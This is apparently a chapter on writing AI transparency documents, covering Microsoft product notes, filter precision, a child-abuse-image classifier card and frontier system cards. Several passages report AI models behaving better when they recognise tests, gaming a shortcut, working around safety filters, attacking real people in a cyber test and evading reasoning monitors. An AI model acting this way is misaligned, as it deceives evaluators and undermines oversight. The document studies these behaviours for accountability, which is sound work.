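A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, regards this as a key problem for evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*,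 2026).

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a narrower measure that addresses this. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether a belief in being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for barely estimating which way the behaviour changed or by how much. The criticism seems right, because a reader of the card can't tell whether to adjust the other safety results up or down.

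Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied agents that met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

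peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got the more worrying result with a newer model. The experiment put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting way to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this couple of days' work very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment. The two studies may also be compatible, since the added line hinted at what the test was about as well as revealing that it was a test.

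Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test, but bad behaviour still counts. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss a failure just because the model thought nothing was real.

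Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. UK AISI built a tool that imitates realistic working environments, and in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. They looked for sabotage and measured whether the models could tell a test from real use. A safety report should include that measurement next to the main result. It matters little for an image generator like MAI-Image, but it matters for Cowork and other agents because they run on language models that can reason about their situation.

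### Standards for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but the team expects that others could extend it fairly easily to fields such as cybersecurity. Most of its questions also make sense for ordinary products. As an illustration, the table applies them to the manual review of MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft's annual report. It doesn't grade the review, because STREAM wasn't meant for image generators.

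| Part of the checklist | What the developer should report | What Microsoft reports on MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The harm in question, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample item with a response | The harms and one borderline image, but no deciding result |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of items, origin of the grading rules, details of the graders, and checks on any AI judge | More than 2,000 images and a manual review, but no grading rules or agreement rate |
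| Test conditions | Exact version, active safeguards, and methods for drawing out the model's abilities | The same baseline safeguards as MAI-Image-1 |
| Results | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | "Only a very small number" of potentially harmful images |
| Comparison | Human performance, or a reason for leaving it out and another reference point | Risk "consistent with Image‑1", without a rate for either |
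| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, time allowed for analysis, and disagreements | Low risk, but none of the other items |

In the last and most unusual row of the checklist, a developer should report how long its staff had to interpret the results before deployment, which would help readers spot a rushed review. It should also state what finding would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered that condition in advance. A team that decides on "low risk" first and then looks for a threshold to support it would find this row hard to fill in honestly.

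*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist. The developers published all three before STREAM appeared, so the comparison can reveal gaps in their reporting but not a failure to follow the standard.

Some test details could help a reader who means harm, such as a sample question about making a pathogen or a precise account of how testers got an answer out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

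STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still meet every requirement. To address this, Samadi has readers make two separate judgments. They score a public claim out of 100 under eight headings, with the most weight on safeguards and residual risk, and then record how much confidence the evidence deserves. A clear, careful document gets a high score even if the company doesn't release the test data, but its confidence label would be medium at best.

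## Writing the document for a product

Test results fill only a small part of most product documents. The rest explains what the product does, which uses it suits, where it fails and what its maker does about the failures. Microsoft's transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot, dated November 10, 2026, is worth examining in detail because people can use the product for almost anything, which makes it hard to document.

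### The Copilot note, section by section

**System behaviour.** Microsoft first describes how Copilot handles a request. Classifiers screen the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the system message, which contains Microsoft's standing instructions to the model. Copilot then decides whether the answer needs a web search and which model should write it. If Copilot searches, its answer links to the pages it used. This section helps anyone investigating a bad answer, because the fault could be in the classifiers, the choice of model, the search or the writing. But Microsoft doesn't name the models. It says only that they come from Microsoft, OpenAI and "other model developers", so a reader can't look up the right system cards.

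**Intended uses.** Microsoft lists eleven intended uses for Copilot, including research, shopping, study quizzes and running errands through Cowork. The list mostly describes features. For example, a student learns that Copilot can write practice tests but not how often the answer key is wrong. A few entries include facts a user would want, such as Microsoft's statement that it takes no commission on shopping suggestions unless it says so.

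**Uses to avoid.** This is the thinnest section. Microsoft mentions scenarios that it recommends avoiding, but its only example is illegal activity, which most readers would already know to avoid. It puts better advice under limitations, so someone who reads only the section on uses will miss it. Microsoft warns there that Copilot can't replace professional help, that its protections for teenagers may miss harmful answers, and that users should closely monitor agents whose actions they can't undo.

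**Limitations.** The best entries give examples that a reader can try in a minute. If Copilot translates "He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and back into English, it may produce "She is a nurse". A filter that treats the word "gay" as a warning sign may block harmless content about gay people. Other entries are too general to use. Microsoft warns of "variations in performance across languages" and adds that English works best, but a Polish speaker can't learn from this how well the product works in Polish.

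**Risk management.** Testers attacked the underlying models with and without safeguards, then the finished application. Microsoft turned what they found into repeatable tests. People scored the first results of each new test, and language models scored the rest. Microsoft doesn't report the results, so readers learn only that it has a testing process. The list of safeguards is more informative because some entries make specific claims that could turn out to be false. For example, Copilot deletes images uploaded to its Vision feature within 30 days of the end of the conversation. If Copilot detects that a user may be suicidal, it stops the conversation and gives details of a crisis line.

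### Performance "as users expect"

Under the heading on performance, Microsoft gives a definition, "the application performs as users expect", but no measurement. It reasons that two people can disagree about how useful the same output is. That is true of some outputs, such as poems, but many of Copilot's tasks have right and wrong answers, including whether a linked page supports the sentence that cites it.

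Copilot can also meet this definition while making mistakes, because Microsoft warns about them repeatedly and a careful reader of the note will expect them. It also meets the definition when a user trusts a wrong answer and never finds out, since that user got what they expected. Microsoft used the same sentence in its February 2026 application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the new format didn't fix the problem.

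The Cowork card does better because Microsoft judges Cowork by whether it completes the requested actions and whether the result matches what the user meant. One test checks for the right recipients, dates and file names, so a team can count the errors. A document for a general assistant could similarly report performance by type of task. User ratings might suit creative work. For factual answers, the document should give the share of claims that the cited page supports, and for actions, the share that the product carried out correctly.

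### Older notes for speech and faces

A narrow service is easier to document because it has one main job and a few ways to get it wrong. In the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Use cases for Speech to text*, the main measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Ten wrong words in a 200-word recording give a rate of 5%. Microsoft considers releasing a new model only if it cuts this rate by at least 5% relative to the current model, for example from 10% to 9.5%.

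The limitations listed in the note are also practical. Accuracy falls if people talk over one another, or if a customer sets the service to American English and someone speaks Swedish. Transcripts of group conversations are better with fewer than 30 speakers. Under "unsupported uses", Microsoft explains that the service labels speakers Guest1, Guest2 and so on, and that customers may not use it to identify anyone. But Microsoft doesn't give the service's own word error rate in the note, and describes detailed fairness results as "coming soon". It has a separate site for those results, *Speech-to-text fairness information*, which also directs customers to guidance on testing the service themselves.

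Microsoft's current note for its Face API gives a closed list of intended uses. Customers must apply for access to facial recognition and choose from approved uses, such as comparing a bank customer's selfie with their photo ID. Government agencies have their own list. Microsoft bars police departments in the United States from using facial recognition, and customers must accept this condition when they set up the service.

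In the rest of the guidance, Microsoft prohibits some uses, tells customers to "avoid" others and asks them to "carefully consider" a few more. Schools and homes for older people fall into the last group because Microsoft hasn't heavily tested the service on people under 18 or over 65. This limitation is useful even without an error rate, because a school that reads it knows it has to run its own tests. The note also explains that a match score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two faces belong to the same person, which is an easy mistake to make.

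### What the 2026 cards added and dropped

The new application cards have a section on models and training data, which the Copilot note lacks. They also have a section on evaluations, where Microsoft lists its tests and describes good and bad results. In the Cowork card, Microsoft counts wrong recipients, unsupported claims and unfinished tasks as "suboptimal outcomes". The term understates errors such as sending a contract to the wrong client, but an auditor can see from the list which failures the team looked for. Microsoft also states that the safeguards were on during these tests.

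Four of the listed quality measures (groundedness, coherence, fluency and similarity) mostly describe text. The custom tests of actions matter more for an agent, because it can write a coherent, fluent email and still send it to the wrong person.

The other main addition is advice for deployers, the organisations that use the product in their own work. Microsoft suggests that they start with a pilot group, check what data each plugin can reach, and teach staff that they are responsible for the actions they approve. It also warns that it doesn't validate skills that customers write for Cowork. Two of the triggers for a Sensitive Uses review now appear as warnings to customers, who are told to avoid uses that could cause serious injury or affect someone's legal status or life opportunities.

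The Cowork card omits some useful material that earlier documents included. It has no counterpart to the nurse example, only a general sentence about bias and a pointer to Anthropic's system cards. It also lacks the instructions for measuring accuracy on site that Microsoft gave customers of its Face API in 2019. A pilot and a review of user feedback are weaker substitutes, because users don't report errors they don't notice.

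The cards are easier to compare than the old notes because they share most of their headings, but they also share whole paragraphs. The cards for Cowork and Microsoft 365 Copilot contain nearly identical advice on consequential decisions and overreliance, although Cowork carries out multi-step tasks and the listed uses of Microsoft 365 Copilot are mostly searching, summarising and writing. A buyer with limited time should start with the sentences that differ.

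### The rules behind Microsoft's documents

The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, required a transparency note for each platform service that Microsoft offered to outside customers. Documentation had to cover capabilities, intended uses, limitations and evidence of accuracy, including how far the evidence applied to uses the team hadn't tested. Teams had to review it every year, and sooner if they added a use, changed how the product worked or learned something new about its performance.

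The strictest rule concerned fitness for purpose. If evidence showed that a product didn't work for one of its intended uses, the team had to either remove the use from customer materials and tell existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. It also had to publish corrected documentation. This gives a writer a reason to keep intended uses specific, such as "transcribes calls in a call centre", because evidence could hardly refute a vague one like "helps you be more productive".

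Microsoft's Face API and its transparency note changed together. In 2019, Microsoft told customers that the service could predict a person's age and gender, but left the limitations of those predictions out of the note. It has since retired the general-purpose features that classified emotion, gender, age, smiles, hair and makeup, citing the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. In the current note, Microsoft tells customers to avoid such inferences altogether. This case doesn't fit the 2022 rule exactly, because Microsoft's stated reason is misuse rather than inaccuracy.

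Microsoft's reviews now apply the core and scenario requirements in the Standard's 2026 successor, and the new platform and application cards follow the successor's division into layers. An auditor who relies on the withdrawal rule should ask Microsoft for the rule's current wording.

### Other companies' formats

Other companies chose different units to document, and the choice affects what a buyer can learn.

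| Company and format | Introduced | What one document covers | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AI Service Card | 2022 | One cloud service, often for a single job such as matching faces | The results may not apply to another job done with the same service |
| IBM, FactSheet | 2018 | An AI model or service, in the style of a supplier's declaration of conformity | IBM also built the format into software that customers use to record facts about their own models, so the author may not be IBM |
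| Google, model card | 2019 for its cloud services | One model | The product around the model may have other safeguards and other failures |
| Salesforce, model card | 2020 | A model behind features of its business software | The customer's own data and settings affect the results |

Amazon's format is the closest to Microsoft's older notes for narrow services. Amazon can report a meaningful error rate because each card covers one job, but a customer who uses five services has to read five cards. IBM's FactSheets are the most useful inside a company, where an auditor can follow a model from development to use. All four formats are several years old, so a buyer should ask for the document that covers the exact service and version on offer and check when the company last revised it.

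### Making a limitation usable

To make the Cowork card's warning about complex tasks usable, the writer has to find out when performance degrades, by how much, what the failure looks like and what the user can do. With invented figures, the result might read:

> In our June 2026 tests, Cowork correctly completed 94 of 100 tasks with up to five steps and 71 of 100 tasks with ten to fifteen steps. In most failures, it used an old version of a file it had changed earlier in the task. For longer jobs, we recommend asking for one part at a time and opening each file before continuing.

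From this, a finance department with a twelve-step monthly report would know to expect trouble in more than a quarter of attempts and where to look for it. It would probably split the report in two. The product team can also work on improving the figures.

A team with no figures can still say what it did. "We tested Polish with 50 short questions and have not tested it on long documents" is less impressive than a claim to support many languages, but it would help a Polish law firm more. The writer should avoid "may" when the team knows the answer. If a feature fails every time on encrypted files, the document should say that the feature can't read them, as Microsoft does for Cowork.

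### Why half of a good filter's flags can be wrong

Claims about safeguards need at least two numbers, and companies tend to publish the more flattering one. Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If a platform runs it on 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad, the filter catches 95 of the bad items and wrongly flags 99 of the good ones. Slightly more than half of its 194 flags are therefore wrong.

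The share of bad items that a filter catches is its recall, and the share of its flags that are right is its precision. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of good items wrongly flagged and *b* the share of all items that are bad, the precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). It therefore depends on how common bad items are, even when the filter stays the same:

| Bad items among 10,000 | Bad items caught | Good items flagged | Flags that are right |
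|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 100 | 9% |

Test sets often contain about as many bad items as good ones, because a team needs plenty of both. A company could truthfully report 99% precision on such a set, yet a customer whose users rarely upload anything bad could find that nine in ten flags are false alarms. If that customer automatically suspends flagged accounts, most of the accounts it suspends will belong to innocent people.

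Accuracy is an even worse measure. In the middle row, the filter classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 items correctly, or just under 99%, but a filter that never flags anything would classify 9,900 correctly.

A document should give the recall, the share of good items wrongly flagged and the proportion of bad items in the test, so that customers can calculate the precision for their own traffic and decide how many reviewers to hire. If a product has several filters, the document should also explain how they overlap. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reports the share of violating images caught by its image filter, by its prompt filter, by at least one of the two, and by the prompt filter alone. If the image filter catches 90 of 100 violating images and the prompt filter catches 60, 56 of which the image filter also catches, the prompt filter adds only four. These measures cover only violating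 images, so a customer also needs to know how many harmless ones the filters block.

### OpenAI's card for a child-abuse-image classifier

The same arithmetic matters most where both kinds of error do serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier on November 16, 2026 that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. Platforms already find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of confirmed material, while a classifier estimates whether a previously unseen image might also show abuse. OpenAI offers the classifier free to vetted organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such images in the United States, helped train and test it.

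Specialists had been asking for documentation of these tools for some time. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting new abuse images. Safety engineers typically couldn't find out how a given classifier worked. Some vendors train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible. François and colleagues wrote that organisations routinely give up on such tools because they can't evaluate them. Vendors stayed silent, they explained, because nobody wanted to be first to publish imperfect results with no competitor's figures for comparison.

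In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, describes OpenAI's model card as the first for a classifier of this kind. OpenAI (2026) included sections on the training data, performance by demographic group, tests by partners, known limitations and how it selected the launch version. According to ROOST, OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and states that it hasn't tested the classifier on video. OpenAI also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

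Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is far more likely to go undetected.

Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card despite this unfavorable figure, and partly because the card disclosed it. Safety teams can use error rates to choose a threshold and decide when a person should review a result, and others can now ask OpenAI to close the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues noted that no one can tell whether competing classifiers do better, since their makers don't publish model cards. The cause of the gap is also unknown. Microsoft found that poor image quality explained some errors in its Face service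 that had looked like a fairness problem, and that poor quality can be concentrated in particular groups. OpenAI would need to check for a similar cause before choosing a remedy.

The people who welcomed it had ties to the classifier or to this kind of documentation. François is the founding president of ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own review software at launch. Mitchell, who also co-wrote both articles, helped invent model cards. Their reasons are still sound, because the published figures show a serious weakness that customers couldn't otherwise have known about.

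People often object that such figures help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection so that a single gap isn't enough to evade detection. The objection is partly valid here because offenders can also read which images the classifier tends to miss, but a platform that doesn't know about the gap has no reason to add another layer.

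Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on real traffic, the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse, but this is the same finding stated another way. If 1,000 flags fall to 520 and the number of abusive images stays the same, precision (the share of flagged images that show abuse) must rise by a factor of 1.9. A buyer also needs to know the actual precision, because it could have doubled from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

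Early partners reported figures that look comparable but measure different things. Newsroom America lists three:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends partly on the company's own policy.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of recall.

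### Keeping the document true after release

A document can become inaccurate when the team changes the product, so every document should carry a date and the version of the product it describes. The Copilot note has a date, and Microsoft has committed to updating it periodically. But because the note doesn't name any models, a reader can't tell whether Microsoft has replaced one since November 10.

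A change log should record what changed and why, in enough detail for a customer to decide whether to test again. An entry such as "Replaced the default model on 3 September; refusals of harmless medical questions rose from 2% to 5%" gives enough detail, while "Minor updates" does not. Microsoft keeps a dated log for its Face service, with an entry in June 2022 for the transparency note and its guidance on human review. When Microsoft retired the note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, it put the date and an explanation at the top of the new card, so that someone following an old reference would know what had happened.

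Replacing the underlying model is the hardest change to document. If the model is the product, the simplest approach is to write a new card. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card* describes the first transcription model under Microsoft's MAI brand and reports its word error rates on a public benchmark. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2 Model Card* describes its successor, including new abilities such as recognising a customer's list of special terms. A hospital that still uses the first model can keep referring to its original card.

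An application keeps its name when its model changes, so the writer has to work out which sentences depend on the model. Microsoft writes in the Cowork card that Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive. This presumably depends on the permissions and tools Microsoft gives the agent, so it should stay true with a new model. Microsoft also writes that Cowork is optimised for English, which a new model could make untrue. The easiest way to manage this is an internal list that links every claim to the test behind it, the version tested and a person responsible. When the model changes, the team repeats the tests and corrects or removes any claim that fails. If the product chooses among several models, as Cowork does, the team should test each one and publish either the weakest result or a separate result for each.

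An update can improve a product's average performance while making it worse for some users. Suppose a speech service has a word error rate of 9% for nine-tenths of its users and 19% for the other tenth, who have a less common accent. The overall rate is 10%. A new model lowers the rate for the larger group to 8% but raises it for the smaller group to 23%, for an overall rate of 9.5%. This is the 5% relative improvement that Microsoft requires before it considers a new speech model, but the service is now noticeably worse for one user in ten. Microsoft reduces this risk by requiring improvement in every main scenario, such as dictation and call centres, and by checking for large gaps between test sets. A company that announces an update as "5% more accurate" should publish those separate results as well.

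Somebody also has to read the finished document all the way through. In the Face API note, Microsoft explains that face detection can attach a numerical label to each face "for the purpose of", followed by a leftover instruction to the writer to insert the purpose. The error was still online in June 2026. A customer deciding whether to label people's faces would want to know the purpose.

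## Writing the safety report for a frontier model

Users can check some claims in a product document by trying the product, but not the claim that a model wouldn't help someone build a biological weapon. The developer of a frontier model has to support such claims with indirect evidence, usually in a system card.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to the same trained model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strict safeguards on biology and hacking, and offers Mythos to vetted organisations with looser ones. After a short introduction, the card has seven parts:

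| Part | Pages | One of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | The model reaches the company's lower threshold for biological weapons but not the higher one |
| Hacking | 14 | It is at least as good at hacking as any model Anthropic had released |
| Harmful requests | 18 | It handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models |
| Agents | 13 | It resisted prompt injection better than earlier Claude models on an outside benchmark |
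| Alignment | 49 | In rare cases it worked around safety filters to finish a user's task |
| Model welfare | 27 | It has a mildly positive view of its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | It beats the previous version on most tests |

Alignment refers to whether a model does what its developers and users intend, and the welfare section covers the possibility that the model has interests of its own. The discussion of training data is less than a page long.

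Several findings are unfavourable. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after incidents in hacking tests. These admissions are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent them, but they don't make the favourable findings easier to check.

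The card depends on two other documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted, assesses the company's models together. Part of the report resembles a safety case. To argue that its models won't secretly work against it, Anthropic defends eight numbered claims, the first being that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways it might be wrong. Because the report covers the models together, the system card only has to explain what the new model changes. This avoids repetition, but a reader who disputes a conclusion in the card may have to look for the faulty premise in the risk report.

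### How Anthropic argued its biology judgement

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two.

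Most of the automated tests suggest that the model reaches CB-1. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA fragments that get past safety screening at companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

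Anthropic states its conclusion about CB-1 with three degrees of confidence. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the findings, it writes that it is hard to be fully confident and that it treats such models as having reached CB-1 as a precaution. After the test results, it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. The safeguards are the same in each case, but anyone who quotes the summary alone will overstate the evidence. Anthropic should have used one wording throughout.

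The judgement on CB-2 was harder. Anthropic used two automated tests built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model had to work out what makes some RNA sequences score higher than others and then design better ones. Its average result beat at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried the task. In the other, it had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Its predictions from reasoning alone were better than those from a basic use of a specialised protein model.

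The model therefore scored above Anthropic's threshold for notable performance on both tests, yet Anthropic decided that it fell short of CB-2. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. They can provide good evidence that a model can't replace an expert, but they can't show that it can. Because the model passed, the tests couldn't settle the question, and Anthropic based its decision mainly on what people found when they worked with the model.

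Experts in biological and chemical defence used the model to develop attack scenarios, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Such a wide gap among three people suggests that the rating depends heavily on the scenario or on how well the expert uses the model.

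The strongest evidence against Anthropic's conclusion came from an exercise on defending crops. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organiser, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

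This sounds close to the definition of CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts. But five teams is a very small sample, and a plant pathologist with a doctorate is much easier to find than one of the world's leading weapons experts. The specialists also noticed that combining certain resistance genes has a drawback, which the model had missed.

Anthropic based its decision on four weaknesses:

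- The model rarely had new ideas and tended to return to the same design.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers.
- It gave guesses as if they were firm figures, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Because a layperson would struggle to catch these errors, they count as evidence that the model can't yet replace an expert. However, the red teamers mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic trains without the usual refusals so that testers can see what the model can do. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the released one, so the experts may have underestimated the released model. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence.

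Anthropic also kept the previous version's extra restrictions on advanced biology research, even though the model had not reached CB-2. This reduces the harm if that judgement is wrong, but it helps less with Mythos, since vetted life scientists can have the restrictions relaxed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. The new card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes larger exercises, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

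Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have led to a different one. This is also the main gap in the September card. Anthropic defines CB-2 in words, reports many scores, and explains why the model falls short, but readers can't tell which results would have changed its conclusion. The STREAM checklist calls for developers to report this. Anthropic could write, for example, "We will treat the model as CB-2 if generalist teams match specialists in two of three scenarios and independent graders give any of their plans at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility." The numbers would be partly arbitrary, and Anthropic might have good reasons to depart from them, but it would then have to explain why, and readers could judge the explanation.

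### What other developers publish

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's. It is the longest OpenAI card among 22 model and system cards that Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered for Free Systems, a newsletter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a useful comparison because the two companies were releasing their best public models in the same week:

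| | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | September 1, with the release | September 3, with the release |
| Length | More than 200 pages | OpenAI's longest in the Free Systems collection |
| Severe risks in the summary | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, misalignment, automated AI research | Hacking, misalignment, models that are harder to monitor |
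| Outside testing | Several organisations, including METR on AI research; Anthropic ran most tests itself | Outside jailbreak testers; Gray Swan on prompt injection |
| Training data | Types of source, web crawler's rules, cut-off in June 2026 | "Diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information |
| Withheld | Names of datasets; some measures of how much AI speeds up its own research | Names of datasets |

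OpenAI opens with the seven points it considers most important about the launch, several of which compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is good evidence of improvement, but a reader also needs to know how many flags remained and whether that number was acceptable.

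The most informative of the seven is a decline. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both findings matter to a company deciding how much to rely on monitoring.

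Google DeepMind, by contrast, puts full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, so a reader who stops at the card will miss most of the argument. In the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, it starts from scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm, and estimates the extra harm that might result. It describes these estimates as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. Because Anthropic's threshold is instead about whose expertise a model can replace, the two companies could agree on every fact about a model and still describe its risk differently.

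Because the version numbers match, auditors could wrongly assume that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) falls under version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The card dates from February, when version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, was in force. Version 3.1 dates from April 17.

Meta publishes a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for Muse Spark, its frontier model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines the report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Extensive documentation is more recent at xAI, and Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the company's first Grok model to have it.

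DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download, released R1 in January 2025 and included a safety assessment in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, and higher with an added system for controlling risks. People who download the weights don't automatically get that system, so for an open-weight model the results without it are more important.

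### Late and missing documents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be transparent about how it assessed their risks. On March 25, 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google still had not published one, a week after a spokesperson had called the documents "forthcoming". The spokesperson also told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it.

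In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google had published a card by then, and replied that it was keeping its commitments. If Google did complete the tests before March 25, as it said, the delay was in writing them up. A card published weeks later is too late for anyone who has already decided to use the model. Google could have published two pages on the first day listing the tests, the result of each and the decision, with the details to follow.

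Calling a release "experimental" or a "preview" doesn't solve this, because people can use the model either way. The label also caused confusion later, when Google DeepMind had to explain in a revised card that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and that the old name now referred to a newer version from May.

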